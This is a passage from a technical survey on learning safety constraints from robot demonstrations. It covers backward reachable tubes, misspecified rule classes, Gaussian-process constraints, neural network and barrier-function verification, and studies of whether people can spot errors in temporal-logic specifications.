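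Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that a learner can't distinguish the failure set from the tube using safe demonstrations. Two experts with the same goal and vehicle have the same options, and therefore the same best policies, even if one must avoid only the failure set and the other must avoid the whole tube. The first expert must also avoid the tube because entering it leads to failure, and the second automatically avoids the failure set because it lies inside the tube.

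The same argument applies to any set that contains the failure set and lies within the tube. All of these sets fit every demonstration, so if the rule class contains more than one of them, the failure set is not identifiable.

A second theorem shows which of these sets the usual training procedure returns. It assumes that the policies include enough randomness for an unconstrained learner to visit every state, and for the expert to visit every state outside the tube. The learner then trains a classifier to separate its own states from the expert's. If ρ(s) is how often a policy visits state s, the ideal classifier is

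c(s) = log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) )

This is infinite exactly in the tube, where the expert never goes. The result relies on these learners tending to forbid every state the expert did not visit. Even with complete coverage, those states include every one from which the expert could not have recovered. Qadri and colleagues note that combining several tasks makes complete coverage a more realistic assumption.

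### Two cars and one obstacle

To see whether this happens with imperfect training, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car whose state consisted of its position and heading. The car had to drive between various starts and goals without hitting a round obstacle of radius 1, while a disturbance pushed it off course. An agile version could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 in either direction, and a sluggish version by up to 0.7.

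For each version, they collected about 200 demonstrations from simulated experts that knew where the obstacle was. They then trained a neural network with Kim and colleagues' multi-task game and used a standard numerical solver to compute the true tubes on a grid of 8 million cells.

The sluggish car had the larger tube because it needed more room to turn away. The learned constraints resembled the corresponding tubes, with errors that Qadri and colleagues attribute to regions covered by too few demonstrations. The evidence for this resemblance comes mainly from plots, since the numerical scores compare the learned constraints with the obstacle itself rather than the tubes.

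The results also explain why researchers rarely noticed the problem in earlier studies. If a robot can stop or turn almost instantly, its tube is nearly identical to the failure set. On the small grid, for example, the expert can change direction in every cell, so its tube contains only (2,2) and (4,2).

For the vehicle that gave the demonstrations, learning the tube may even be an advantage, since a controller has to act before it is too late to avoid a violation. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, exploit this by using the learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe. They then train a safety filter that changes an ordinary controller's commands as little as possible. In four simulated systems, including a car and a quadrotor, their filters outperformed two earlier methods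 and did about as well as filters trained on the correct labels.

### Which transfers become too cautious

Qadri and colleagues consider what happens when one vehicle uses a constraint learned from another. They reason from the sizes of the tubes and did not test these transfers experimentally. They assume the vehicles differ only in how strongly they can steer and change speed, so a less agile vehicle's tube contains a more agile vehicle's tube.

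A constraint learned from a sluggish vehicle makes an agile one too cautious. At 20 metres per second, a car that followed the lorry's rule would have to stay at least 50 metres from the wall, although it needs only 25 metres to stop. If it started 40 metres away at that speed, it would already be breaking the rule, so a planner would find no permitted trajectory even though the car could stop easily.

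A constraint learned from a perfectly agile vehicle is just the failure set. A less agile vehicle can use this constraint without becoming too cautious if its planner accounts for the vehicle's own dynamics.

Qadri and colleagues' assumptions don't support their further claim that a constraint from a moderately agile vehicle makes a sluggish one too cautious. A sluggish vehicle that can avoid failure can do so without entering its own tube, which contains the moderately agile vehicle's tube. The borrowed constraint therefore forbids nothing that the sluggish vehicle could safely do. For example, if the lorry starts braking 50 metres from the wall, its distance at every lower speed v is v²/8, twice the v²/16 that the car's rule requires, so it never breaks that rule.

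Applying the car's rule to a lorry is dangerous when the controller checks only the current state. At 40 metres from the wall and 20 metres per second, the lorry satisfies the rule but can no longer avoid the wall. A planner that looks far enough ahead would have kept the lorry out of that state.

Real vehicles may not fit this ordering. If one brakes better and the other turns better, neither tube necessarily contains the other, and transfer in either direction could cause excessive caution.

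### Features that do not depend on the vehicle

The theorem about the tube lets the constraint be any function of the state, so the rule class is wide enough to contain the tube, but a narrower class might not be. Suppose the learner in the example of the road and the wall can use only position, and the demonstrations include drivers who creep right up to the wall. Every position in front of the wall is then safe at some speed, so a rule based on position alone has to permit all of them. The rule forbids only the wall itself, which is equally correct for the car and the lorry.

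Qadri and colleagues similarly propose learning constraints from features that do not depend on the dynamics and that the new system can match. They point out that those who argue for reward transfer often assume such features without saying so. They have not tested the idea for constraints.

A rule that leaves out speed can still depend on the dynamics. Upstream of a waterfall, the current may be faster than a particular boat, so the boat will go over the edge whatever it does. A learner that considers only position would forbid that stretch of river, and the ban would still apply to a boat fast enough to escape. If the true rule concerns speed, a class based on position can't express it.

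The evidence from other rule classes is only indirect. The temporal formulas that Cho and colleagues learned still make sense when the coloured regions move, but the tests changed the surroundings and not the agent's abilities. Zhang and colleagues analyse how errors in a learned model of the motion affect the recovered constraint when the rule's form is known but its parameters are not. This is a related problem, but within a single environment.

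As future work, Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. Each tube contains the failure set, so their intersection does too. Combining the car with the lorry gives the car's tube again, and adding slower lorries would not shrink it. To get close to the failure set, the method needs at least one very agile system, or several that fail to recover in different situations.

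Researchers have taken this approach further for rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity in a reward. Its own method chooses the dynamics for the expert's next demonstration. It first goes through all the available options in turn, then picks the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The method has no direct equivalent for hard constraints, because it relies on rewards that are linear in known features and on an expert whose choices shift gradually as the reward changes.

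## What happens when the true rule lies outside the class?

On the small grid, no solid rectangle can forbid (2,2) and (4,2) but permit (3,2), so a learner that considers only single rectangles can never return the true rule. Whether anyone notices the error depends on which trips the expert makes.

| Demonstrations | Rectangles that fit | What the one-rectangle learner concludes | Lists of cells that fit |
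|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (2,2) to (4,2) | (3,2) is unsafe, which is wrong | 8 |
| A and C | (2,2) alone | (4,2) is safe, which is wrong | 64 |
| A, B and C | None | Some assumption must be wrong | 1, the true rule |

The learner can detect the misspecification from all three trips, because no rectangle fits them, but not from A and C alone. From those two trips, it tests (4,2) by supposing that the cell is unsafe and looking for a rule that still fits. A rectangle that covers both (2,2) and (4,2) would also cover (3,2), which the expert crossed, so no rule fits and the learner certifies (4,2) as safe. A learner that considers every list of cells would leave (4,2) undecided, along with the other five cells in columns 4 and 5, so 2⁶ = 64 lists remain.

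Recording trips A and C a thousand more times would not expose the error. It would show only if an expert took a longer route to avoid (4,2). Until an expert happens to make such a trip, the class fits every demonstration perfectly, and the robot has a certificate that a forbidden cell is safe.

### How many shapes are enough?

Chou and colleagues studied this problem in their 2019 paper on parametric constraints, for forbidden regions made up of simple shapes such as boxes. Let N* be the smallest number of shapes that describes the true region, and N the number the learner assumes. For systems that move in discrete steps, they prove that:

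- If N is at least N*, every state the learner certifies as safe or unsafe really is so.
- If N is smaller than N*, either kind of certificate can be wrong.

The first result holds because surplus shapes can be empty, which keeps the true rule in the class. The paper's counterexample for the second is a region that needs two boxes. A learner that assumes a single box makes the same mistake there as with trips A and B.

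The demonstrations can show that N is too small, but never that it is large enough, because some part of the forbidden region may not have affected any trip. A designer therefore needs an upper bound from another source. Even if that bound is very loose, the certificates will be correct, but there may be few of them.

Suppose the learner on the grid has seen A and C and allows up to two rectangles. Then 19 rules fit: (2,2) alone, or (2,2) together with any of the 18 rectangles in columns 4 and 5. The learner no longer certifies (4,2) as safe, but it also stops certifying the five harmless cells around it. It can certify only the eight cells the expert crossed, the same result as if it had considered every list.

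### Growing the class until it fits

Without a known bound on the number of shapes, Chou and colleagues start with one shape and add another whenever nothing fits. Given A, B and C, the method adds a second rectangle and finds the true rule. Given only A and B, or only A and C, one rectangle fits, so the method stops with the wrong rule. The number of shapes approaches N* as demonstrations cover the space, so the certificates become reliable only in the limit.

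In their experiment with the U-shaped obstacle, which needs three boxes, the method temporarily used a class with too few boxes to represent the obstacle. After the second of six demonstrations, two boxes still fitted the data, and the learner marked some safe ground as unsafe. The third demonstration forced it to add a box, which removed the false markings but also reduced the area it could certify.

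The diagonal obstacle in the same paper was shaped like a capital I, which no finite number of upright boxes can match exactly. Fitting the data took three boxes after one demonstration, five after two, and six after three or four. The recovered shape was close to the true one, but the condition for the guarantee could never hold.

Chou and colleagues also state that growing the class in this way produces no spurious shapes, meaning that every recovered shape touches the true forbidden region. Their proof assumes that removing a shape that covers only safe states would leave every refused path explained. This holds if each refused path has a single doubtful state, but not in general. Suppose the expert's only trip is from (1,2) to (5,2), and the expert detours through row 1 instead of going straight along row 2. The refused path crosses (2,2), (3,2) and (4,2), so a rectangle covering only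 (3,2) explains the detour even if (3,2) is safe.

A robot can also detect that its class is too small while it is working. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, an arm learned about a shelf from two demonstrations, assuming that one box could describe the obstacle. On its way round the shelf, it hit a second object that the demonstrations had not revealed. Its sensors showed only that some point on the hand had made contact, but no single box could fit the demonstrations, the contact and the free space the arm had already crossed. The program switched to two boxes, and the arm reached its goal after moving its joints by 8.19 radians in total, compared with 18.24 for a version that used neither the demonstrations nor the boxes. This method needed a collision to reveal the error, which is an acceptable risk for a slow-moving arm but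 too dangerous for a car.

### Making allowances for the expert

When no rule fits, the class may be wrong, or the expert may have taken an inefficient route. To allow for inefficient routes, Chou and colleagues add slack to the search. The learner must still permit everything the expert did, but it no longer has to explain every path the expert rejected. It looks for the rule that explains the most of them. They used this method for the human demonstrations with the robot arm, where the class was right but people's routes were inefficient.

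When the class is wrong, slack hides the error. On the grid with A, B and C, a one-rectangle learner with slack can explain one of the two detours by forbidding either (2,2) or (4,2). It then treats the other detour as clumsiness and the other forbidden cell as safe. Without slack, the designer would have seen from the same data that something was wrong. It is therefore worth reporting how many refused paths a learner with slack leaves unexplained, especially if they all cross the same place.

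*Learning When to Stop* (2026) makes a similar compromise for agents that imitate an expert and must halt when they can no longer do so reliably. If the expert's policy is outside the class, the policies that exactly match the recordings of the expert may not include a good approximation to it. The paper therefore doesn't require an exact match, and accepts some unnecessary stops in the familiar environment to reduce late ones in the new environment. It measures misspecification by how often the best policy in the class would depart from the expert in either environment. The learner can't determine this number from the recordings, because they don't show what the expert would do in the new environment.

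### Averaging over the rules that fit

A broad rule class leaves many states undecided, and a robot that must obey every possible rule may find no route. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning* deals with this by giving each rule a probability. It starts with a prior over the whole class, removes every rule that conflicts with the demonstrations, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The robot then plans a route that is probably safe and updates the probabilities with what it senses on the way.

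In one simulation, a quadrotor carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown width, after a single demonstration. The averaging method violated an average of 0.54 constraints per run, compared with 1.30 for a planner that sampled possible rules and tried to satisfy all of them, and 9.10 for one that avoided only states already proven unsafe. In a second simulation, a maze with five partly known obstacles, the averaging method reached the goal at an average cost of 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a planner that required guaranteed safety.

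For these tests, the researchers drew the true rule at random from the rules that fitted the demonstrations, so it was always in the class and the prior was exactly right. The results show that averaging handles uncertainty within a class well, but the tests did not cover true rules outside it.

On the grid with A and C, averaging over rectangles changes nothing because only one rectangle fits. That rectangle gets a probability of 1 whatever the prior, so the learner is certain that (4,2) is safe. Robots may also fail to prepare for events that their class excludes. To save time, the quadrotor program can work out backup plans in advance, and it skips any combination of sensor readings that no box could produce.

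Limiting the class to known features has the same effect. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) infers constraints from people's preferences between demonstrations. Its version for known features repeatedly picks a feature and tries changing either whether it counts as a constraint or the weight of its penalty. This version can represent uncertainty about any feature on the list, but not about whether the list is complete.

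In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) criticize robots that learn what people want by finding the hypothesis most likely to be correct, without checking whether any of them is. In one example, a person keeps pushing a robot's arm down because cups should stay close to the table, but the robot has no feature for height above the table.

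Bobu and colleagues' remedy uses β, which measures how closely a noisy expert optimises. Most methods fix β in advance. Theirs estimates it together with the objective, and treats a low value for every hypothesis as a sign that the class can't explain the person's behaviour.

The same idea should work for constraints, within limits. If a learner on the grid believes that only (2,2) is forbidden, trip B looks inefficient because the expert took four moves where two would have been enough. Considering only the straight route and the two shortest detours, the probability of the detour through column 5 is 1/(e²ᵝ + 2). This probability is highest at β = 0, so trip B would set off the alarm. Trips A and C would not, because both are efficient under the false rule.

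Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong hypothesis can explain a person's input fairly well, and that the robot then treats the misspecification as slight noise. They expect this to happen more often with more expressive classes, and see no solution except much more, and more varied, human input. Their experiments covered only motion planning with a few features.

### Constraints without a fixed shape

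A learner can also avoid choosing the wrong shape by not fixing one in advance. Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, represent the constraint as a Gaussian process (GP), which is a probability distribution over functions. Given data about a function, a GP provides a best estimate of its value at every other point, with a standard deviation that grows with distance from the data.

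The method has three steps:

1. For each moment of a demonstration, test whether the KKT conditions could hold if the unknown constraint had no effect there. If they could not, the expert must have been touching the boundary.
2. Use the same conditions to work out which way the boundary faces at that point. Discard the point if more than one direction is possible, for example because the vehicle's own limits could also explain the path.
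3. Fit a GP that is zero at the remaining points and slopes in the right direction, with a penalty for treating demonstrated states as unsafe.

The first two steps don't depend on any shape, so the same evidence could train another kind of model. Chou and colleagues compared the GP with unions of boxes and with a neural network trained on the same boundary points. Each entry in the table gives the percentage of states wrongly marked safe, then the percentage wrongly marked unsafe. The cautious GP marks a state safe only if the estimate plus two standard deviations is still on the safe side.

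| Forbidden region | GP, best estimate | GP, cautious | Boxes | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall of a hollow cup | 0.004 / 0.02 | 0 / 3.5 | 22.6 / 5.3 | 52.7 / 0 |
| High ground on a hilly map | 1.7 / 0.4 | 0.07 / 64.8 | 5.9 / 0.1 | 15.6 / 0 |
| Two boxes | 3.2 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 86.6 | 0 / 0 | 10.9 / 0 |
| Tree made of three ellipsoids | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.004 / 31.4 | 14.9 / 0.2 | 23.4 / 0 |
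| Obstacles for a three-jointed arm | 1.4 / 0.7 | 0.01 / 70.6 | 17.2 / 0.8 | 15.0 / 0.2 |

When the region was two boxes and the learner had that information, the box method made no mistakes and the GP did worse. In the other four cases, the box method wrongly permitted far more than the GP. Part of that gap comes from the experimental limits, which were 20 boxes and an hour of computing for the hills, and six boxes and two hours for the tree. But allowing more boxes would have made the search even slower, because its difficulty grows exponentially with the number of boxes.

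The Gaussian process assumes that the constraint is smooth rather than that it has a particular shape. Its probabilities are correct only if the true constraint is a typical draw from the chosen distribution, which in these experiments favoured smooth functions. The estimate rippled around the flat faces of the two boxes and was hollow inside them, because no expert had been there. It also marked as safe the centre of two hills whose boundary few demonstrations had touched.

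The GP's standard deviation is large far from the data, which prevents the kind of false certainty that the one-rectangle learner has about (4,2). On the hilly map, this caution reduced the share of states wrongly marked safe from 1.7% to 0.07%, but raised the share wrongly marked unsafe from 0.4% to 65% (see the third column of the table). A loose bound on the number of shapes leads to the same tradeoff.

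Chou and colleagues also used the GP to plan routes with at least a 90% chance of being safe. All eleven plans they show for the car and the tree obeyed the true constraint, but eleven plans are too few to check the 90% figure. The method still requires the expert's reward, the equations of motion, and the variables that the constraint depends on. Zhang and colleagues add that GP methods scale poorly with the amount of data.

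### When a feature is missing

The features that a rule may refer to help define the rule class. A learner must treat two situations alike if they have the same value for every feature, so a true rule that distinguishes them is outside the class, however flexible the formula. The temporal rule "avoid blue until green" was an example.

Suppose drivers must keep a gap of 20 metres to the next car on a dry road and 40 metres in rain, and each wants to follow as closely as the rule allows. The recordings show the learner the gaps but not the weather. If every recording comes from a dry day, the learner will conclude that 20 metres is always enough, and nothing in the data will reveal the error, just as with (4,2).

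Suppose the data also include recordings from rainy days, when drivers stay 40 metres back even though 30 would have suited them better, so 30 must be forbidden. But on dry days, drivers pass through 30 metres on their way to 20, so 30 must be allowed. No function of the gap alone, whether a threshold or a neural network, fits both sets of recordings, and a learner that requires an exact fit will detect the conflict. A learner with slack may instead treat the rainy-day gaps as timid driving.

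### When there are too many features

Including every available feature can bring the true rule into the class, but the learner may still fail to recover it. Gaurav (2025) tested this approach in *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations*, a thesis that extends the work on soft constraints discussed earlier. The true rule for two simulated robots was that one position coordinate must not fall below −1. Gaurav gave a neural network all the state and action features, 24 for HalfCheetah and 121 for the Ant. The class contained the true rule, but the learned constraint did not resemble a step at −1. Gaurav attributes this to overfitting, since there is less data per feature as features are added.

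The resulting policies also matched the expert less well with all features than with only the relevant one. The mismatch was 5.20 against 3.43 on HalfCheetah and 2.95 against 2.49 on the Ant. These differences are weak evidence because the standard errors are up to 1.70. The plots of the learned constraints are more convincing.

So Gaurav looks for the features that matter. The method compares the expert's recordings with those of an agent that ignores the constraint. For each feature, it measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic), then picks the feature with the highest value. In a slower version, the learner then infers a constraint from the features chosen so far, trains a new agent to obey it, and compares again. This pushes duplicate features down the ranking. When Gaurav added an exact copy of the relevant feature to a pole-balancing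 task, the slower version lowered the copy's median rank from second to fourth.

The slower version ranked the correct feature first on HalfCheetah in three of five runs. On the Ant, it ranked the correct feature sixth out of 121 on average, compared with tenth for the faster version. When Gaurav used a statistical test to decide where to stop, the method kept six features for HalfCheetah and four for the Ant, including the correct one both times. On a motorway task with 16 features, it kept seven, including all five that Gaurav considered relevant.

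This makes a large class manageable, but it can push the true rule out of the class. In the rain example, the weather would never pass the test. A driver can't change the weather, so it rains equally often for experts who obey the rule and for agents who ignore it. The test finds features that the constraint causes the expert to change, but it misses those that only determine when the constraint applies, such as the officer at the red light. Gaurav also notes that, without knowing the right features, it is hard to tell whether the selection has worked.

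### Simple rules over learned features

A learner could also keep the rule simple and let its parameters depend on the situation. *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (2025) does this for decisions x made in a context s. It starts with a fixed, simple set Z, such as an interval, and learns how to stretch and shift it:

permitted decisions in context s = { A(s)z + b(s), for every z in Z }

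For the drivers, Z could be the interval from 0 to 1. If A is 100, and b is 20 on a dry road and 40 in rain, the permitted gaps run from 20 to 120 metres on a dry road and from 40 to 140 metres in rain. The rule for any given day is an interval, but the class lets that interval change with the weather. The paper also gives an example in which a learned constraint reproduces a policy with a sudden jump, which no method that learns only the objective can do.

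Giving Z more dimensions makes the class more flexible, but the designer still chooses Z and can choose wrongly. If Z is convex, for example, stretching and shifting it produces only convex sets, so for a fixed context this class can't describe the permitted cells of the small grid.

A neural network could construct the features as well. Gaurav decided against this because people may be unable to interpret such features and models built on them may not generalise to new data. A network also cannot construct a feature from information it never receives. If s leaves out the weather, b has the same value in rain as on a dry road, so the learner can again learn only a single minimum gap for both conditions.

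## Can a learned rule be checked before it is used?

After trips A and C, the one-rectangle learner returns a rule that forbids only (2,2). A program could correctly prove that a robot's policy never enters (2,2), but the robot might still drive through (4,2). Engineers therefore distinguish verification, which shows that a policy obeys a given rule, from validation, which checks whether that rule is the right one.

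Computers can do most of the verification because the policy and the rule are both mathematical objects, but validation needs someone who knows what the rule is for. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), a paper on software models, argues that validation cannot be fully automated because it depends on human judgement.

### Boxes and other polytopes

A polytope is among the easiest rules to verify. A program checks one state against Hx ≤ h by making one comparison per face, or 12 comparisons for a box in six dimensions.

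A robot's future position is usually uncertain, so the program may have to check a range of states. Suppose a robot is between 2.3 and 2.7 metres along a corridor and moves forward by half a metre. It ends up between 2.8 and 3.2 metres, and if the stretch from 3 to 4 metres is forbidden, the program can't approve the move. In more dimensions, the possible states may form a polytope Gx ≤ k, and the program looks for an x that satisfies both Gx ≤ k and the inequalities that define the forbidden region, Hx ≤ h. This is a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly even with thousands of unknowns. If no such x exists, the robot can't be in the forbidden region.

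When the motion is linear, a polytope of possible states remains a polytope after each step, so the program can repeat the test for a whole trip. For other kinds of motion, it can use a slightly larger polytope that contains the true set. An overlap may then be a false alarm, but if the larger polytope has no overlap, the true set has none either.

The checks so far apply to a single rule. The "safe, unsafe or unsure" queries of Chou and colleagues cover every rule in the consistent set, but answering them requires solving a mixed-integer program, which can take exponential time.

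### Model checking and monitoring

The standard technique for checking temporal formulas is model checking. The checker takes a model of the robot and its surroundings and searches for a run that breaks the formula, which it returns if it finds one. It first converts the formula into an automaton, as ILCL does. With the three automaton states for "avoid blue until green", a 15-cell grid has 45 combinations of cell and automaton state. The checker starts from the robot's initial combination and follows every move the policy might make. If it never reaches the state for "blue entered too early", no run breaks that part of the rule. The robot must also reach green eventually, so the checker looks for loops that could keep it from green forever.

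Checking is difficult because the number of combinations multiplies. Ten robots on the same grid have 15¹⁰ joint positions, about 577 billion, and the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Continuous positions must first be grouped into cells or other sets.

Run-time monitoring takes much less computation. A monitor updates the automaton as the robot moves and stores only the automaton's current state, so it works even if the policy is a huge neural network. But it shows only that the run so far has not broken the rule. If the robot may run forever, no finite run can break "eventually reach green". The monitor may also raise the alarm too late, as with the lorry that has not yet hit the wall but can no longer stop. To intervene in time, it would need the backward reachable tube, which can't be computed without a model of the motion.

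### Putting bounds on a neural network

Testing a network on a million states proves nothing about the states in between. A verifier instead calculates bounds that hold for every input in a range. Many networks are built from ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a tiny constraint network with two of them, where x is a robot's heading error and a positive output means "forbidden":

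c(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − 1.5

Suppose we want to prove that the learned rule permits every x from −1 to 1. The simplest method bounds each neuron separately: each outputs at most 1, so c is at most 0.5, which isn't enough for a proof. The bound is loose because the two neurons can't both be active at once.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. When x is between −1 and 1, the first neuron is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels out, so the sum of the two neurons is at most 1. So c is at most −0.5, which completes the proof.

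Larger networks usually need a second technique, called branch and bound. If the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier splits the range and checks each part separately. In the example, the simpler method would have worked if the range had been split at 0, because on each side one neuron is always 0. In the worst case, the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The verifier can instead give the exact equations to a general-purpose solver, which avoids loose bounds but tends to be slow.

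### What network verifiers can handle

An annual competition tests these tools on standard problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 24 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108.

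| Problem set | Network parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved by the winner | Solved by the third-best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 9 |
| Image classification, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 137 |
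| Image classification, large network | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 15 |

The aircraft problems show how much the tools have improved. When researchers first posed them, some runs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each.

The network with 138 million parameters has limited relevance to learned prohibitions because its properties concern small changes to a particular picture, whereas a safety certificate has to hold for every state the robot could be in. The two control sets in the table come closest to that requirement, but they have at most six inputs, compared with 113 for the Ant robot. Even a small network can be hard to verify, as in the quadrotor set, where only two tools solved more than nine problems.

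Verifiers can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues penalised one tool for 94 answers, another for 58, and the winner for one. Some penalties were for missing or invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous than false proofs. False proofs are hard to detect when no other tool can find a counterexample. On 200 problems with vision transformers, the tool ACT reported a proof every time, while the winner reported 123. That may be a real advance, but the problem set's designers had removed most of the networks' known failures, so the set is a poor test of whether proofs are correct. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

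### Proving that a robot can stay safe

Checking a constraint network on its own doesn't show that a robot can obey it. Control barrier functions address this by assigning each state x a number B(x) and letting the robot operate only where B(x) is at least 0. For a system that moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control input, a valid barrier function meets two conditions:

1. Every state with B(x) ≥ 0 is in the safe set.
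2. In every such state, some available u gives ∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term in the second condition is the rate at which B changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may therefore fall while it is positive, but the robot must be able to stop the fall when B reaches 0.

For a car at distance d from a wall, with speed v and maximum braking rate b, a suitable function is B = d − v²/(2b), the distance left over after an emergency stop. B stays constant under full braking, so the second condition holds wherever B is at least 0. Now suppose the lorry that brakes at 4 uses the car's function, with b = 8. At 30 metres from the wall and 20 metres per second, B is 5, but it falls by 10 per second even under full braking. With α(B) = B, the sum is −5, so a verifier would return this state as a counterexample.

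When B is a neural network, the verifier must bound its slope as well as its value. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extend linear bounds to cover the slope. They divide the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and compute linear bounds on the network, its slope and the robot's dynamics in each one. If the bounds neither prove the conditions nor show a violation, the program splits the simplex along its longest edge and tries again.

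On a network with two layers of 64 neurons, their method took 1.7 seconds, while dReal, a solver that works with the exact equations, took 635 seconds. On a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, their method took 145 seconds and dReal timed out. Another test, also on a network with two layers of 64 neurons, took 36 minutes and about 3 million regions, so verification time depends on more than network size.

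The proof depends on the equations for f and g and on the safe set. If a learner has wrongly included (4,2) in the safe set, a verifier will approve a barrier function that lets the robot go there.

### Can people tell when a rule is wrong?

Researchers often recommend temporal formulas because people can read them and, presumably, notice errors in them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this with signal temporal logic (STL), a version of temporal logic for quantities that vary over time. They first reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed such specifications were interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

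Their experiment had 62 participants. Some were volunteers from the general public and others came from research groups in formal methods, the field that develops such logics. Participants saw the starting position in a grid-based game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red's agents, which never moved. After instructions and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases and chose one of three answers:

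- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because some plan satisfies it and still lets blue lose.

The specifications appeared as raw formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer.

They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have been right about 50% of the time.

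Participants were usually right about valid specifications, but they were wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed blue to lose, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they find one winning plan, without considering every plan the specification permits. A gap in a learned prohibition would be easy to miss in the same way. For example, the formula that ILCL learned for visiting red, green and blue in order works for most trajectories but fails if the agent starts in red.

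Translating the formulas into English did not significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred the translations. The length and depth of the specifications, which had between 17 and 49 symbols, made no significant difference either. Participants more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (rank correlation 0.28). But the 13 who knew the field best had the same high confidence in their answers whether they were right or wrong.

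The experiment was harder than some real checks would be. Everyone was new to the task, and participants had to decide whether a specification guaranteed a win, which involves more than spotting a missing prohibition. People did better on a simpler task in Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), *Little Tricky Logic*. There, students and researchers who knew linear temporal logic judged whether a single trajectory satisfied a formula. They had only two possible answers, which also made guessing easier. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed those results, they again found signs that people had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match.

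Teaching has not solved the problem so far. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested active learning, a standard teaching method in which people work through problems themselves. Participants averaged 65% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and those who had no active learning did about as well as those who had it, with or without feedback.

### Showing people examples

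Siu and colleagues recommend testing other ways to present a specification, such as showing it with examples of the behaviour it allows. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) provides some evidence that this could help. It describes ASQ-IT, a system that lets people request recordings of an agent that match a temporal-logic query. Participants without training in logic could form suitable queries and understand the results, but some did not understand how to constrain the agent's behaviour and mostly ignored that part of the query. Participants were also choosing what to look at, which is easier than judging everything a rule permits.

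Even specialists benefit from examples. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), a formal description of dangerous traffic situations, was written by logicians who used a program called STL Debugger and found it useful. The program generates examples for a draft formula, so its author can see where the formula differs from what they meant.

A formula makes this kind of search easier. A program could look for a trajectory that satisfies the learned formula but differs as much as possible from the demonstrations, then ask a person whether it should be allowed. For the rule about red, green and blue, judging one trajectory that starts in red and stays there would be enough to expose the error.

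### A readable rule from unlabelled driving

A rule that is too complicated to read might still have a readable description. In 2023, Baert, Leroux and Simoens, in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, used neural networks to produce a logical rule for continuous spaces, where their earlier method of going through every state is impossible. The method has four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the states that experts visit. It will reconstruct familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly.
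2. Train a policy that ignores the constraint, and record the states it visits.
3. Score all the recorded states by their reconstruction error. A high error suggests that the experts were avoiding a state that would have been useful.
4. Train a second network to predict these scores. Its first layer makes linear comparisons, its second joins them with "and", and its third joins the results with "or", so a person can read it as a formula.

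The test was a simple navigation task with one forbidden region. The researchers also replaced some of the expert recordings with ones from agents that ignored the rule. They scored the learned region by its overlap with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Recordings that ignore the rule | Learned forbidden region | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | x < 10.9 and y > 7.6 | 0.86 |
| 10% | x < 11 and y > 6.2 | 0.81 |
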